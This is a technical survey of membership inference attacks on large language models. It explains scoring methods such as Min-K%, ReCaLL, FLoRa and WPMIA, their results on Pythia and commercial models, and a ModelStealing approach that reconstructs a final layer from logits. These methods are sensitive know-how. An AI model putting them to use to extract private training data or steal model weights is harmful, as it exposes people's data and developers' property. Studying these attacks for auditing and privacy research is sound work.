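# Membership inference on large language models from logits, using model-stealing techniques

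## Membership inference and the outputs it can use

Membership inference means trying to work out, from a trained model's behaviour, whether a particular piece of data was in its training set. Texts in the training set are called *members*, and all others *non-members*. The idea began in genomics. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) recounts how N. Homer and co-workers showed that an outsider could tell whether a specific genome was in the database behind a set of published statistics. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to machine-learning models. It gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease, where anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns the patient's diagnosis. The paper's attack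 reached a median accuracy of 94% on models that Google's service had built from 10,000 retail records and 74% on models that Amazon's had built from the same number, compared with 50% for guessing.

With language models the question has spread well beyond medical privacy, largely because developers stopped publishing what they train on. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, point to the lawsuits that news publishers such as the New York Times have brought over copyrighted text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried a membership test on just this kind of dispute. They took 100 books from a collection known to hold copyrighted works, cut 100 snippets from each, and ran the test against GPT-3. For nearly 90% of the books, it flagged more than half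 of the snippets as training data. (They had set the threshold with older, well-known books as members and books from 2023 as non-members, so some of what the test picked up may be the age of the prose.)

The same paper used the test to check *unlearning*, the removal of material from a model after training. A model that was supposed to have unlearned certain copyrighted books could still produce related content. Membership tests can also help find contaminated benchmarks, where a good score means little because the questions were in the training data. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a company could estimate the chance of contamination with a membership test instead of searching all its web text. Privacy auditors like the method because, according to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), it works on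 the model as it is, while other ways of measuring leakage require changes to how the developer trains the model.

### From a text to a loss

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a vector of *h* numbers, the *hidden state*. A matrix *W*, the *final layer*, turns this vector into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In the notation of Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, with *g(p)* for the hidden state that follows a prompt *p*:

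$$z = W \cdot g(p), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The matrix has a row for each token and a column for each entry of the hidden state, and it has many more rows than columns. In the LLaMA models, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192. This difference makes it possible to recover the layer from outside the model.

Services that show token scores usually show *log-probabilities*, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the softmax outputs, and only for the few most likely tokens. Logprobs carry almost the same information as logits. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) explains that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to an added constant.

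The *loss* on a text measures how badly the model predicted it. It is the sum, over all the tokens, of the negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$\ell(\theta, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and *x* for the text.

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, *mat*, *sofa* and *moon*, the logits after "the cat sat on the" might be 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, whose natural logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. If the text continues with *sofa*, that token adds 1.41 to the loss, whereas *mat* would have added 0.41. If the token after *sofa* has a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69, so the loss over the two tokens is 2.10, or 1.05 per token. Many attacks use the per-token loss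 to compare texts of different lengths. Adding 10 to each of the first three logits, to make them 12, 11 and 10, would not change the probabilities or the loss.

At each position, the loss uses only the logprob of the token that came next. An attacker who sees the logits for the whole vocabulary therefore has much more information than the loss provides.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

In nearly every membership attack, the attacker computes a score from the text and the model, picks a threshold, and declares every text on one side of it a member. The simplest score is the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. Wang and colleagues define scores so that low values indicate membership, while Carlini, Chien and colleagues use high values. The two conventions differ only in sign, but they are easy to confuse when moving between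 papers.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues define membership inference as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some distribution, trains a model on it and tosses a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the adversary either a text from the training set or a fresh text from the same distribution, and the adversary has to say which it was. Members and non-members must come from the same distribution, because if they differ in date or subject, an adversary can win without learning anything from the model.

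Researchers test an attack on texts they know to be members or non-members. Wang and colleagues use 2,000 of each. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags as members, so an FPR of 0.5% means 10 false alarms among 2,000 non-members. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that it correctly flags at the same threshold. Flagging texts at random gives equal rates on average, so at an FPR of 0.5% it would flag about 10 of the 2,000 members. An attack that correctly flagged 200 members at that FPR would have a TPR of 10%, which is 20 times better than chance.

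Moving the threshold to raise the TPR usually raises the FPR too. The *AUC* (area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR) summarizes this trade-off in one number. It equals the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. With 2,000 of each, there are four million such pairs, and an AUC of 0.7 means that the attack ranks 2.8 million of them correctly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many extra models for comparison, on language models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, its AUC stayed below 0.7.

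An attack can have a respectable AUC and still be unable to identify members reliably. Carlini, Chien and colleagues show this with the plain loss attack on an image classifier. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it ranked as the most likely members. On the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. It could therefore reliably identify some non-members, but no members. At an FPR of 0.1%, it detected no members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) finds the same weakness in most attacks that apply one threshold to every example, because they cannot distinguish an easy text outside the training set from a hard text in it.

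Carlini, Chien and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, the value for random guessing, yet it completely breaches the privacy of the people it identifies. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low, fixed FPR, which has since become the usual measure.

False alarms matter even more when members are rare. The test above has equal numbers of members and non-members, so an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.5% flags 200 members and 10 non-members, and 95% of the flagged documents are members. If a publisher runs the same attack on 100,000 documents, of which only 1,000 were in the training data, it flags 100 members and 495 non-members, so five in six flagged documents are false alarms.

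Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. At an FPR of 0.5%, the result depends on the scores of the ten most member-like of 2,000 non-members, so Wang and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, computed by resampling the data 1,000 times. Carlini, Chien and colleagues mention FPRs as low as 0.001%. A test with 2,000 non-members cannot measure a rate that low, because it would correspond to only 0.02 false positives.

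### What the attacker can see

How good a score can be depends on what the attacker gets from the model, and there are three broad levels.

With *text-only access*, the attacker sees the text the model writes but not its probabilities, and usually estimates them by sampling. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) give the model the beginning of a text, sample the next word 100 times, and compare the samples with the actual next word. They repeat this at every position, using only 10 samples on commercial models to save money. Hallinan and colleagues have the model continue the text many times and measure how much of the true ending appears in the continuations.

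With *logit access*, the attacker can obtain logits or logprobs but not the weights. The attacker can then compute the likelihood of a whole text, and so its loss, from one pass through the model, whereas sampling methods have to query repeatedly, as *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) notes. Logit access can also be partial. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, they knew of no production service that returned the complete logits. OpenAI's service returned logprobs for the top few tokens and let users set a *logit bias*, which adds a number to chosen tokens' logits.

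An attacker with *weight access* has the model's parameters and can compute any *gradient*, the vector showing how the loss on a text would change with each parameter. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but normally only the developer can do it with a closed commercial model.

The literature has no settled names for these levels, and the terms "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box" are almost useless unless defined. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) adds another label, "score-based black-box". The table shows how much usage varies.

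| Work | Label | What the attacker has under that label |
|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | black-box | The full vector of output probabilities |
| Shi and colleagues | black-box | The probability of each token in a text |
| Wang and colleagues | black-box | The loss on a text, and generated samples |
| Wang and colleagues | gray-box | The logits |
| Yi and Li | gray-box | The model's tokenization, and even per-token logits |
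| Yi and Li | black-box | Generated text only |
| *Have You Ever Seen Them?* | score-based black-box | Confidence scores, logits, probabilities or token likelihoods |
| Hallinan and colleagues | white-box | The loss or token logits, among other internals |
| Wu and Cao | gray-box | Queries, plus some of the training data |

The same attack can thus be called black-box in one paper and white-box in another. Shi and colleagues, who invented Min-K%, a score built from a text's least likely tokens, call it black-box, while Hallinan and colleagues list it among the white-box attacks in their comparison. Wu and Cao instead base the distinction on what the attacker knows about the training data. This knowledge matters whatever access the attacker has to the model, because many strong attacks, including those of Wang and colleagues, need a sample of known members and non-members to learn from.

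### The Pile and Pythia

Scoring a membership inference attack requires knowing which texts were in the training data, and outsiders don't know this for most commercial models. Researchers therefore use models with open training data, especially models trained on the Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). The Pile is an 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, biomedical articles, court opinions and computer code. Its creators set aside two random samples of 0.1% each for validation and testing, and each sample holds more than 1 GiB of text. These held-out texts work well as non-members because the random split gives them the same distribution as the rest of the collection.

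Pythia is a family of 16 language models trained on the Pile (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with hidden states of 512 to 5,120 numbers. Each size has two versions, one trained on the original Pile and one on a copy with near-duplicates removed. All eight models of each version were trained on the same data in the same order, so a researcher can vary model size while holding the data fixed. Wang and colleagues test their attacks on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

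The labels are not fully reliable. Gao and colleagues warn that some documents may appear on both sides of the split, and Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed further duplicates before running the tests in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*. Some text labeled as member data may also never have been used to train the standard models. The original Pile has 334 billion tokens in Pythia's tokenization, but training stopped at about 300 billion, so up to a tenth of the text may have been left out. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to use the published record of the data each model was trained on. The deduplicated Pile was covered in full, because it has 207 billion tokens and the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

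Wang and colleagues tested their attack, *ModelStealing*, on this pairing. The attack needs only logit access to the model. The attacker first uses the logits from many prompts to reconstruct the final layer, up to an unknown linear transformation, and then uses the reconstruction to compute the gradient of a text's loss with respect to that layer. Computing this gradient normally requires the weights. A classifier trained on such gradients, from texts already known to be members or non-members, then produces the membership score.

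## Tests computed directly from output probabilities

ModelStealing takes many steps to turn logits into a membership score. Older tests need only the probability the model gave to each token of the text, and sometimes a few extra queries, to compute a score with a one-line formula. Any attack with logit access has to beat these baselines.

### The scores and how they fail

The plain loss test misclassifies some texts because loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A standard software licence has a low loss under almost any model, while a list of chemical names can have a high loss even under a model that trained on it. Most of the other tests are designed to correct for this.

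One correction divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

$$\frac{\ell(\theta, x)}{\mathrm{zlib}(x)}$$

Repetitive text has low loss but also compresses to a small size, so dividing the loss by the compressed size stops it from looking like a member. But zlib only finds repeated strings. It compresses "the capital of France is Paris" about as well as "the capital of France is Turin", while a language model gives the true sentence a much higher probability. The division therefore fails to correct for much of the variation in how hard texts are to predict.

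The *reference test* replaces the compression program with a second language model and subtracts that model's loss from the target's. This corrects for difficulty much better if the second model was trained on similar data but not on the text being tested. Duan and colleagues found it hard to meet both conditions because developers collect their data from the same web. Most of the reference models that Duan and colleagues tried gave poor results.

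Min-K%, from Shi and colleagues, ignores the easy tokens. If *S* is the set of the *k*% of positions where the true token had the lowest probability, the score is the average loss over those positions alone:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The idea is that an unseen text probably contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on the text would have raised them. (Wang and colleagues describe Min-K% as averaging the tokens with the smallest loss, which is the opposite end.)

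Suppose that a model gives the five tokens of a text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.02, 0.9 and 0.4. Their negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69, 3.91, 0.11 and 0.92, so the loss is 5.85, or 1.17 per token. Min-K% with *k* = 40 averages the negative logarithms of only the two least likely tokens, those with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4, which gives 2.41. Now suppose that training on the text had raised the 0.02 to 0.10 and left the others unchanged. The loss per token would fall by 0.32, to 0.85, and the Min-K% score by 0.80, to 1.61. Min-K% is more sensitive here because it averages over two tokens instead of five. Its score would not have changed if training had instead raised the 0.8 to 0.99. A rare surname can also raise the score of a training text, making it look like a non-member.

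Min-K%++, a 2024 refinement by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, compares each token with the alternatives at the same position:

$$\frac{\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its own probability. The test then averages the lowest *k*% of these values, and a high average indicates membership. In the earlier example with *mat*, *sofa* and *moon*, the mean is −0.83 and the standard deviation 0.65, so *sofa* scores −0.88 and *mat* 0.65. An unlikely word lowers the score less at a position where many words were possible, such as the first name of a new character. However, the attacker needs the full distribution at every position, which a service that returns only the top few logprobs does not provide.

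The neighbourhood test makes *n* slightly altered copies of the text, usually by swapping a few words with the help of another language model, and compares losses:

$$\ell(\theta, x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, \tilde{x}_i)$$

If training lowered the loss on a text's exact wording, the text should have a clearly lower loss than its neighbours, which are copies with some words substituted. But a clumsy substitution raises the loss even if the model never saw the original text. The test is also slow, because ten neighbours require eleven passes through the model for each text.

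ReCaLL, which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RECALL*, introduced, changes the context instead of the text. The attacker puts a prefix *P*, made of texts known to be non-members, in front of the candidate and measures how the average log-likelihood (LL, the negative of the per-token loss) changes:

$$\mathrm{ReCaLL}(x) = \frac{LL(x \mid P)}{LL(x)}$$

Log-likelihoods are negative, so a text whose log-likelihood falls from −2.0 to −2.4 after the prefix is added scores −2.4/−2.0 = 1.2, and one that falls from −2.0 to −2.1 scores 1.05. Members tend to score higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that putting unfamiliar text in the context works a little like fine-tuning the model on that text, in that it disturbs predictions the model had memorized and has less effect on text that was unfamiliar anyway.

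The result depends heavily on the prefix. On 32-word Wikipedia snippets with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, a single fixed prefix gave an AUC of 0.882, a random prefix for each text gave 0.690, and the prefix least similar to each text gave 0.572. Xie and colleagues also tried prefixes of one to twelve texts and reported the best result, which somewhat inflates their main scores, although a prefix of one text already beat the other tests.

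### Near-random results on the Pile

Early reports of strong attacks on language models mostly concerned models that had been fine-tuned or had gone through their training data ten times or more. In 2024, Duan and colleagues instead tested models with ordinary pretraining, running five attacks (loss, reference, zlib, neighbourhood and Min-K%) on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the Pile's training split and non-members from its test split, and cut each passage to at most 200 words. They ran the tests on seven of the Pile's sources and on the Pile as a whole.

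Almost none of the attacks worked. On the Pile as a whole, AUCs for the largest model ranged from 0.511 for the neighbourhood test to 0.558 for the reference test. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the zlib test reached 0.717 on one model. The attacks worked slightly better on larger models and less well when duplicates were removed from the training data.

The paper gives two main causes for the failure. One is that developers train these models on an enormous amount of text for only about one pass. Duan and colleagues tested the attacks on Pythia's saved checkpoints, each time taking members from the most recent 100 training steps to avoid mixing old and new data. Performance began near chance, rose sharply within a few thousand steps, and then gradually declined as training continued. They think the model overfits early, when it has trained on little data relative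 to its size, and generalizes better later. In separate models trained for different numbers of passes over their data, attack performance rose roughly in line with the number of passes. This second experiment is more direct evidence because it varies the repetition itself.

The other cause is that non-members can closely resemble members. A held-out article that quotes a famous speech is formally a non-member, but the model has trained on much of its wording. For each held-out text, Duan and colleagues counted the share of its seven-word sequences that occur somewhere in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 39.3% for arXiv papers and 76.9% for GitHub. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the attacks did better. However, overlap cannot fully explain how well the attacks perform, because they work best on GitHub, which has the highest overlap of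 these sources.

When a small fraction of the tokens in real members was changed, the attacks classified these near-copies as non-members, often with higher confidence than for true non-members. If a model was trained on a slightly different edition of an author's book, such a test would give the author the wrong answer.

### Scores since 2024 depend on the test set

Tests published since then have scored much higher, but on different data. Most of these results come from three test sets. MIMIR, from Duan and colleagues, draws on the Pile and comes in versions that limit how much wording non-members share with the training data. Non-members have unusually little overlap in the 7-gram version, while members and non-members are much more alike in the 13-gram version. WikiMIA, from Shi and colleagues, uses Wikipedia articles about older events as members and articles about events after the model's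 training as non-members. Yi and Li updated it as WikiMIA-25, with members from January 2015 to December 2016 and non-members from March to September 2025.

The table gives AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Test set | Reported by | Loss | zlib | Neighbourhood | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, random split | Duan and colleagues | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.516 | – | – |
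| MIMIR, 13-gram | Xie and colleagues | 0.544 | 0.543 | 0.538 | 0.550 | 0.570 | 0.558 |
| MIMIR, 7-gram | Yi and Li | 0.744 | 0.721 | 0.697 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.732 |
| WikiMIA, 32 words | Yi and Li | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.657 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.861 |
| WikiMIA-25, 32 words | Yi and Li | 0.730 | 0.722 | – | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.961 |

ReCaLL is clearly the best test on the Wikipedia sets. In January 2026 it was still the strongest logit test that Yi and Li measured there, and it scored 0.910 on the newer model Qwen3-8B-Base, where no other logit test scored above 0.63. ReCaLL loses this advantage on MIMIR. Plain loss beats every later refinement on the 7-gram version, and the best score in the table for the 13-gram version is 0.570.

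The choice of non-members can matter more than the choice of test. For the same model, the plain loss test has an AUC of 0.485 on the Pile's mathematics problems with randomly chosen non-members and 0.929 with non-members selected by MIMIR's 7-gram filter. The Wikipedia sets have a similar problem, since a test can do well on them by distinguishing old subjects from new ones.

Logprobs can improve even attacks designed to work without them. Yi and Li's SimMIA normally estimates word probabilities by sampling, then compares them with and without a non-member prefix, much as ReCaLL does. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, it had an AUC of 0.853 on WikiMIA-25 from text alone. The AUC rose to 0.870 with knowledge of how the service splits text into tokens, and to 0.937 with the logprobs returned for generated tokens.

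### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Here the same kind of arithmetic works extremely well, because the attacker often has an ideal reference model: the base model from which the developer started. Wang and colleagues call their version FLoRa. It divides the loss after fine-tuning by the loss before:

$$\mathrm{FLoRa}(x) = \frac{\ell(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}, x)}{\ell(\theta_{\text{base}}, x)}$$

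Suppose a difficult member has a loss of 2.5 per token under the base model and 2.0 after fine-tuning, while an easy non-member goes from 1.25 to 1.20. The plain loss test wrongly ranks the non-member as the likelier member, because its loss after fine-tuning is lower. Dividing each text's fine-tuned loss by its base loss gives 0.80 for the member and 0.96 for the non-member, which ranks them correctly. The base loss reflects how hard each text is, so dividing by it leaves mostly the effect of the fine-tuning.

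Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six Pythia models and two Llama models for one epoch (one pass through the data) on texts from the Pile's validation set. They used 500 texts, about 220,000 tokens, according to the appendix with the full scores, but 1,000 texts according to the main text. FLoRa's AUC ranged from 0.947 on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to 0.987 on Llama-2 7B. At an FPR of 0.5%, it identified 91% to 97% of members. However, with 500 non-members, this rate allows only two or three false positives, and the confidence interval for the smallest model is very wide.

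The fine-tuned model's loss by itself did much worse, with AUCs from 0.613 to 0.777 on the Pythia models. Dividing it by the zlib size gave AUCs from 0.680 to 0.773 and identified no members at an FPR of 0.5%. So the recency of the training cannot be the only reason for FLoRa's success, which comes mostly from the comparison with the base model.

FLoRa detects that a model was trained on a text long before the model can recite it. Wang and colleagues had models generate 20 continuations from the first 50 tokens of a training text, then used FLoRa to pick one. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the chosen continuation matched the true next 50 tokens for 0.8% of texts after one epoch, 59.2% after three and 89.8% after four.

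Attacks do not always score near-perfectly on larger and more uniform datasets. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen existing methods on eleven datasets, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.754. To see why, they fine-tuned a Pythia model for three epochs on 10,000 synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy and measured the change in loss at 10 million tokens. Per-token loss fell by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on non-members from the same source. Most of the improvement came from learning the subject, which lowers the loss on both groups.

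The tokens with the largest improvements were nearly useless for distinguishing members from non-members. They tended to be technical terms that occur throughout the dataset. Members were easier to distinguish at tokens where fine-tuning had made the prediction worse, because predictions worsened less for texts in the training set. Averaging over the whole text obscures this difference, since one technical term whose loss falls by 8 counts as much as 80 tokens whose loss falls by 0.1.

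Chen and colleagues therefore count votes instead of averaging. Their attack, WBC, slides a window of *w* tokens along a text of *n* tokens and asks, at each position, whether the reference model's total loss in the window exceeds the fine-tuned model's:

$$T(w) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{ref}} > \sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}\right]$$

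The final score averages this fraction over several window sizes. A huge outlier can affect only the windows that contain it, and each of those counts only once. WBC averaged an AUC of 0.839 over the eleven datasets, and at an FPR of 1% it identified 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method. It needs the loss at every token from both models, but not their weights. Some standard model-serving software can return these losses for the user's own text.

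Two other attacks also concentrate on hard tokens. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses only the positions where the model's top prediction is wrong, on the grounds that fine-tuning still raises the correct token's probability there when the text is a member. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) selects the tokens with the lowest probabilities under the fine-tuned model, as Min-K% does, and compares them with the same tokens under a reference model.

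Self-prompt calibration, which Wenjie Fu and colleagues proposed in 2023, improves the reference model instead. The attacker prompts the fine-tuned model to generate text, fine-tunes a second model on that text and uses it as the reference. Because the second model also learns the style and vocabulary of the private data, the comparison cancels some of the general improvement that Chen and colleagues found on both members and non-members. Unlike FLoRa and WBC, this method requires the attacker to train a model.

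### Attacks without logprobs

Many commercial services return only text. An older family of text-only attacks alters the beginning of a text and checks how much the model's continuation changes. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks do no better than guessing on pretrained models, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51 on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

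PETAL, the attack by He and colleagues, estimates the loss from generated tokens. The attacker feeds in the text up to each position, takes the first token the model generates, and measures how close in meaning it is to the true one. If the true token is "love", it probably had a fairly high probability if the model generates "like", and a lower one if it generates "hate". The attacker converts similarity to probability using a straight line fitted on an open model, where both are visible. He and colleagues used GPT-2 xl for this, and found similar slopes, between 3.47 and 3.83, on four quite different models. The attacker then runs the ordinary loss test on the estimated log-probabilities.

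PETAL performs nearly as well as the loss test it approximates. On WikiMIA its AUC was 0.64 for Pythia, 0.58 for LLaMA2-13B and 0.60 for Falcon, the same as the loss test on each. On MIMIR it averaged 0.67 for the Pythia model, compared with 0.70 for the loss test. It therefore shares the loss test's weaknesses. It also requires knowing where the target's tokens begin and end, so Yi and Li do not count it as a fully text-only method.

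The attack in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, published in September 2026 under the name WPMIA, works with whole words and so avoids that requirement. At each position the attacker samples the next word several times. An exact match with the true word counts as 1, and a different word gets partial credit that shrinks quickly as its meaning moves away:

$$K(x_i, \hat{x}) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(e(x_i), e(\hat{x})) - 1}{\tau}\right)$$

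Here *e* turns a word into a vector representing its meaning, and the cosine measures how similar two such vectors are. With τ = 0.2, a word with a cosine similarity of 0.8 gets a credit of 0.37. The average credit is the word's estimated probability, and averaging the logarithms of these estimates over the text gives a log-likelihood.

The attacker estimates this log-likelihood three times: for the text alone, after a prefix of known non-members, and after a prefix of known members. The score is the difference between the two prefixed values, divided by the value without a prefix:

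$$\frac{\widehat{LL}^{\text{non-member}}(x) - \widehat{LL}^{\text{member}}(x)}{\widehat{LL}(x)}$$

Most of the test's power comes from the prefixes. On 32-word WikiMIA texts with the Pythia model, the estimated likelihood alone had an AUC of 0.588. Adding the non-member prefix raised this to 0.755, and using both prefixes raised it to 0.848. The prefixes need correct labels and fitting subject matter. Swapping three of the seven texts in each prefix lowered the AUC to 0.487, and using correctly labeled GitHub code as the prefixes lowered it to 0.565.

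On commercial models, WPMIA caught an average of 42.0% of members at an FPR of 5%. The average covers a wide spread:

| Model | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.663 | 22.1% |

These figures come from a subset of WikiMIA-25 with 120 members and 120 non-members, each 32 words long, excluding the few texts used in the prefixes. An FPR of 5% means about six false positives. The developers have not confirmed that any of the members were in their training data. The labels are based on dates, with Wikipedia text from 2015 and 2016 as members and text from 2025 as non-members, so the scores may partly reflect how well the attack separates old subjects from new ones.

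Repeating a test can also give a very different result. SimMIA had an AUC of 0.867 on Claude-4.5-Haiku in Yi and Li's paper, but 0.605 when the WPMIA paper repeated the test. That gap is larger than one would expect from the small number of texts alone.

The estimation is expensive even when each estimate uses only ten samples. Making three estimates at each of 7,898 word positions took 236,940 requests per model before retries. This cost $78 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, $241 for Claude-4.5-Haiku and $267 for GPT-5-Chat, or about a dollar per 32-word text on the two more expensive models.

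## Attacks that use gradients from the full model

The gradient of a text's loss has one entry for every model parameter. The largest Pythia model that Wang and colleagues tested has 6.9 billion parameters, so an attacker with its weights gets 6.9 billion numbers per text. ModelStealing adapts attacks that use this full gradient to work with the small part that logits reveal.

### Why a gradient might reveal membership

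Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model in many small steps. Each step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on a small batch of training examples. If this continues until further steps no longer help, the average gradient over the training set is close to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta, x_i) \approx 0$$

Training directly pushes the gradient towards zero on the training texts, but not on other texts. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, argue that every training example therefore leaves a footprint in the gradients. They expect this footprint even in a model that predicts new data well, because a gradient with millions of entries cannot generalize from a much smaller training set.

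But the equation describes only the average gradient, and the attacker has to judge a single text. For example, a model with one parameter could have three training texts whose gradients are 4, −1 and −3. The average is zero, though none of the gradients is. A non-member with a gradient of 2 would look more like a member than the training texts with gradients of 4 and −3. Language model training also usually stops after about one pass through the data, when even the average may be far from zero. Wang and colleagues call the argument "only a loose motivation" for their attacks.

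### From image classifiers to language models

Nasr and colleagues first tried a simpler use of the weights, giving the attack the outputs of the model's hidden layers. This did not help. On AlexNet, an image classifier, the attack distinguished members from non-members with 74.6% accuracy using the final output alone, and adding the outputs of the two layers before it did not change the accuracy.

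How much gradients helped the attack depended on the model. On AlexNet, an attack using the last layer's gradient was right 75.1% of the time, hardly better than one using the output. On DenseNet, a more modern classifier that labeled 82% of new images correctly, the attack using outputs was right only 54.5% of the time, while the attack using gradients was right 74.3% of the time.

The attack was a neural network that processed each layer's gradient in a separate component and combined the results into one score. It learned from 25,000 known members and 5,000 known non-members, so the attacker already knew half of DenseNet's 50,000 training images.

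Nasr and colleagues also found a much simpler signal in the *norm* of the gradient, a single number that measures its size. In a model trained on shopping records, the norm of the last layer's gradient fell during training for members but not for non-members.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a test for language models called GradNorm, which flags a text as a member if its gradient norm is below a threshold. They tried the 1-norm (the sum of the entries' absolute values), the 2-norm (the vector's ordinary length) and the infinity-norm (the largest absolute value). For the gradient (3, −4, 0, 0), the norms are 7, 5 and 4. The gradient (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5) has the same 2-norm, but a 1-norm of 10 and an infinity-norm of 2.5. The three norms therefore give some idea of how concentrated a gradient is as well as how large.

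They applied each norm to the gradient with respect to the parameters and to the gradient with respect to the *input embedding*, the vectors that represent the text's tokens at the model's input. Only the infinity-norm of the input-embedding gradient worked, which weakens the motivation further, since the argument about training concerns the parameters. Even this version was inconsistent, with an AUC of 0.654 on the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters (0.667 in another of the paper's tables), 0.480 on the one with 2.8 billion and 0.636 on the one with 6.9 billion. At an FPR of 0.5%, it never identified more than 0.5% of members, so its most confident guesses were no better than chance.

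MoPe, an attack that the same four researchers published in 2023, uses the model's weights without computing a gradient. It adds random noise to the weights and measures how much the text's likelihood falls. On the 1-billion-parameter model, its AUC was 0.557.

### Training a classifier on gradient norms

The attacker can compute many norms and train a classifier to weigh them, rather than choosing one. Wang and colleagues take all three norms of each layer's gradient and of the input-embedding gradient. This gives about 450 features for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 1,170 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. "Layer" here must mean each weight matrix or bias vector, because 1,170 features at three norms each require 390 gradients, and the larger model has only 32 transformer layers. Even so, that model's full gradient has about six million times as many values as there are features.

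They trained two classifiers on these features. One is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features to a probability. The other is a neural network with hidden layers of 250, 100 and 10 units. They trained both on 10,000 known members, each 2,048 tokens long, and 10,000 known non-members from the Pile's validation split. The members make up about 0.01% of the deduplicated Pile. (The paper gives less than 0.001%, which would fit a sample of 1,000.) Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could guess enough members of a commercial model's training set, since many models train on Wikipedia, but they concede that non-members are harder to find.

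The number of known texts matters most for confident identification. These are the results on the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Known texts of each kind | Logistic regression, AUC | Logistic regression, TPR at 0.5% FPR | Neural network, AUC | Neural network, TPR at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.671 | 6.0% | 0.529 | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 5.7% | 0.734 | 5.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.763 | 3.3% | 0.743 | 12.1% |
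| 10,000 | 0.786 | 5.5% | 0.777 | 22.0% |
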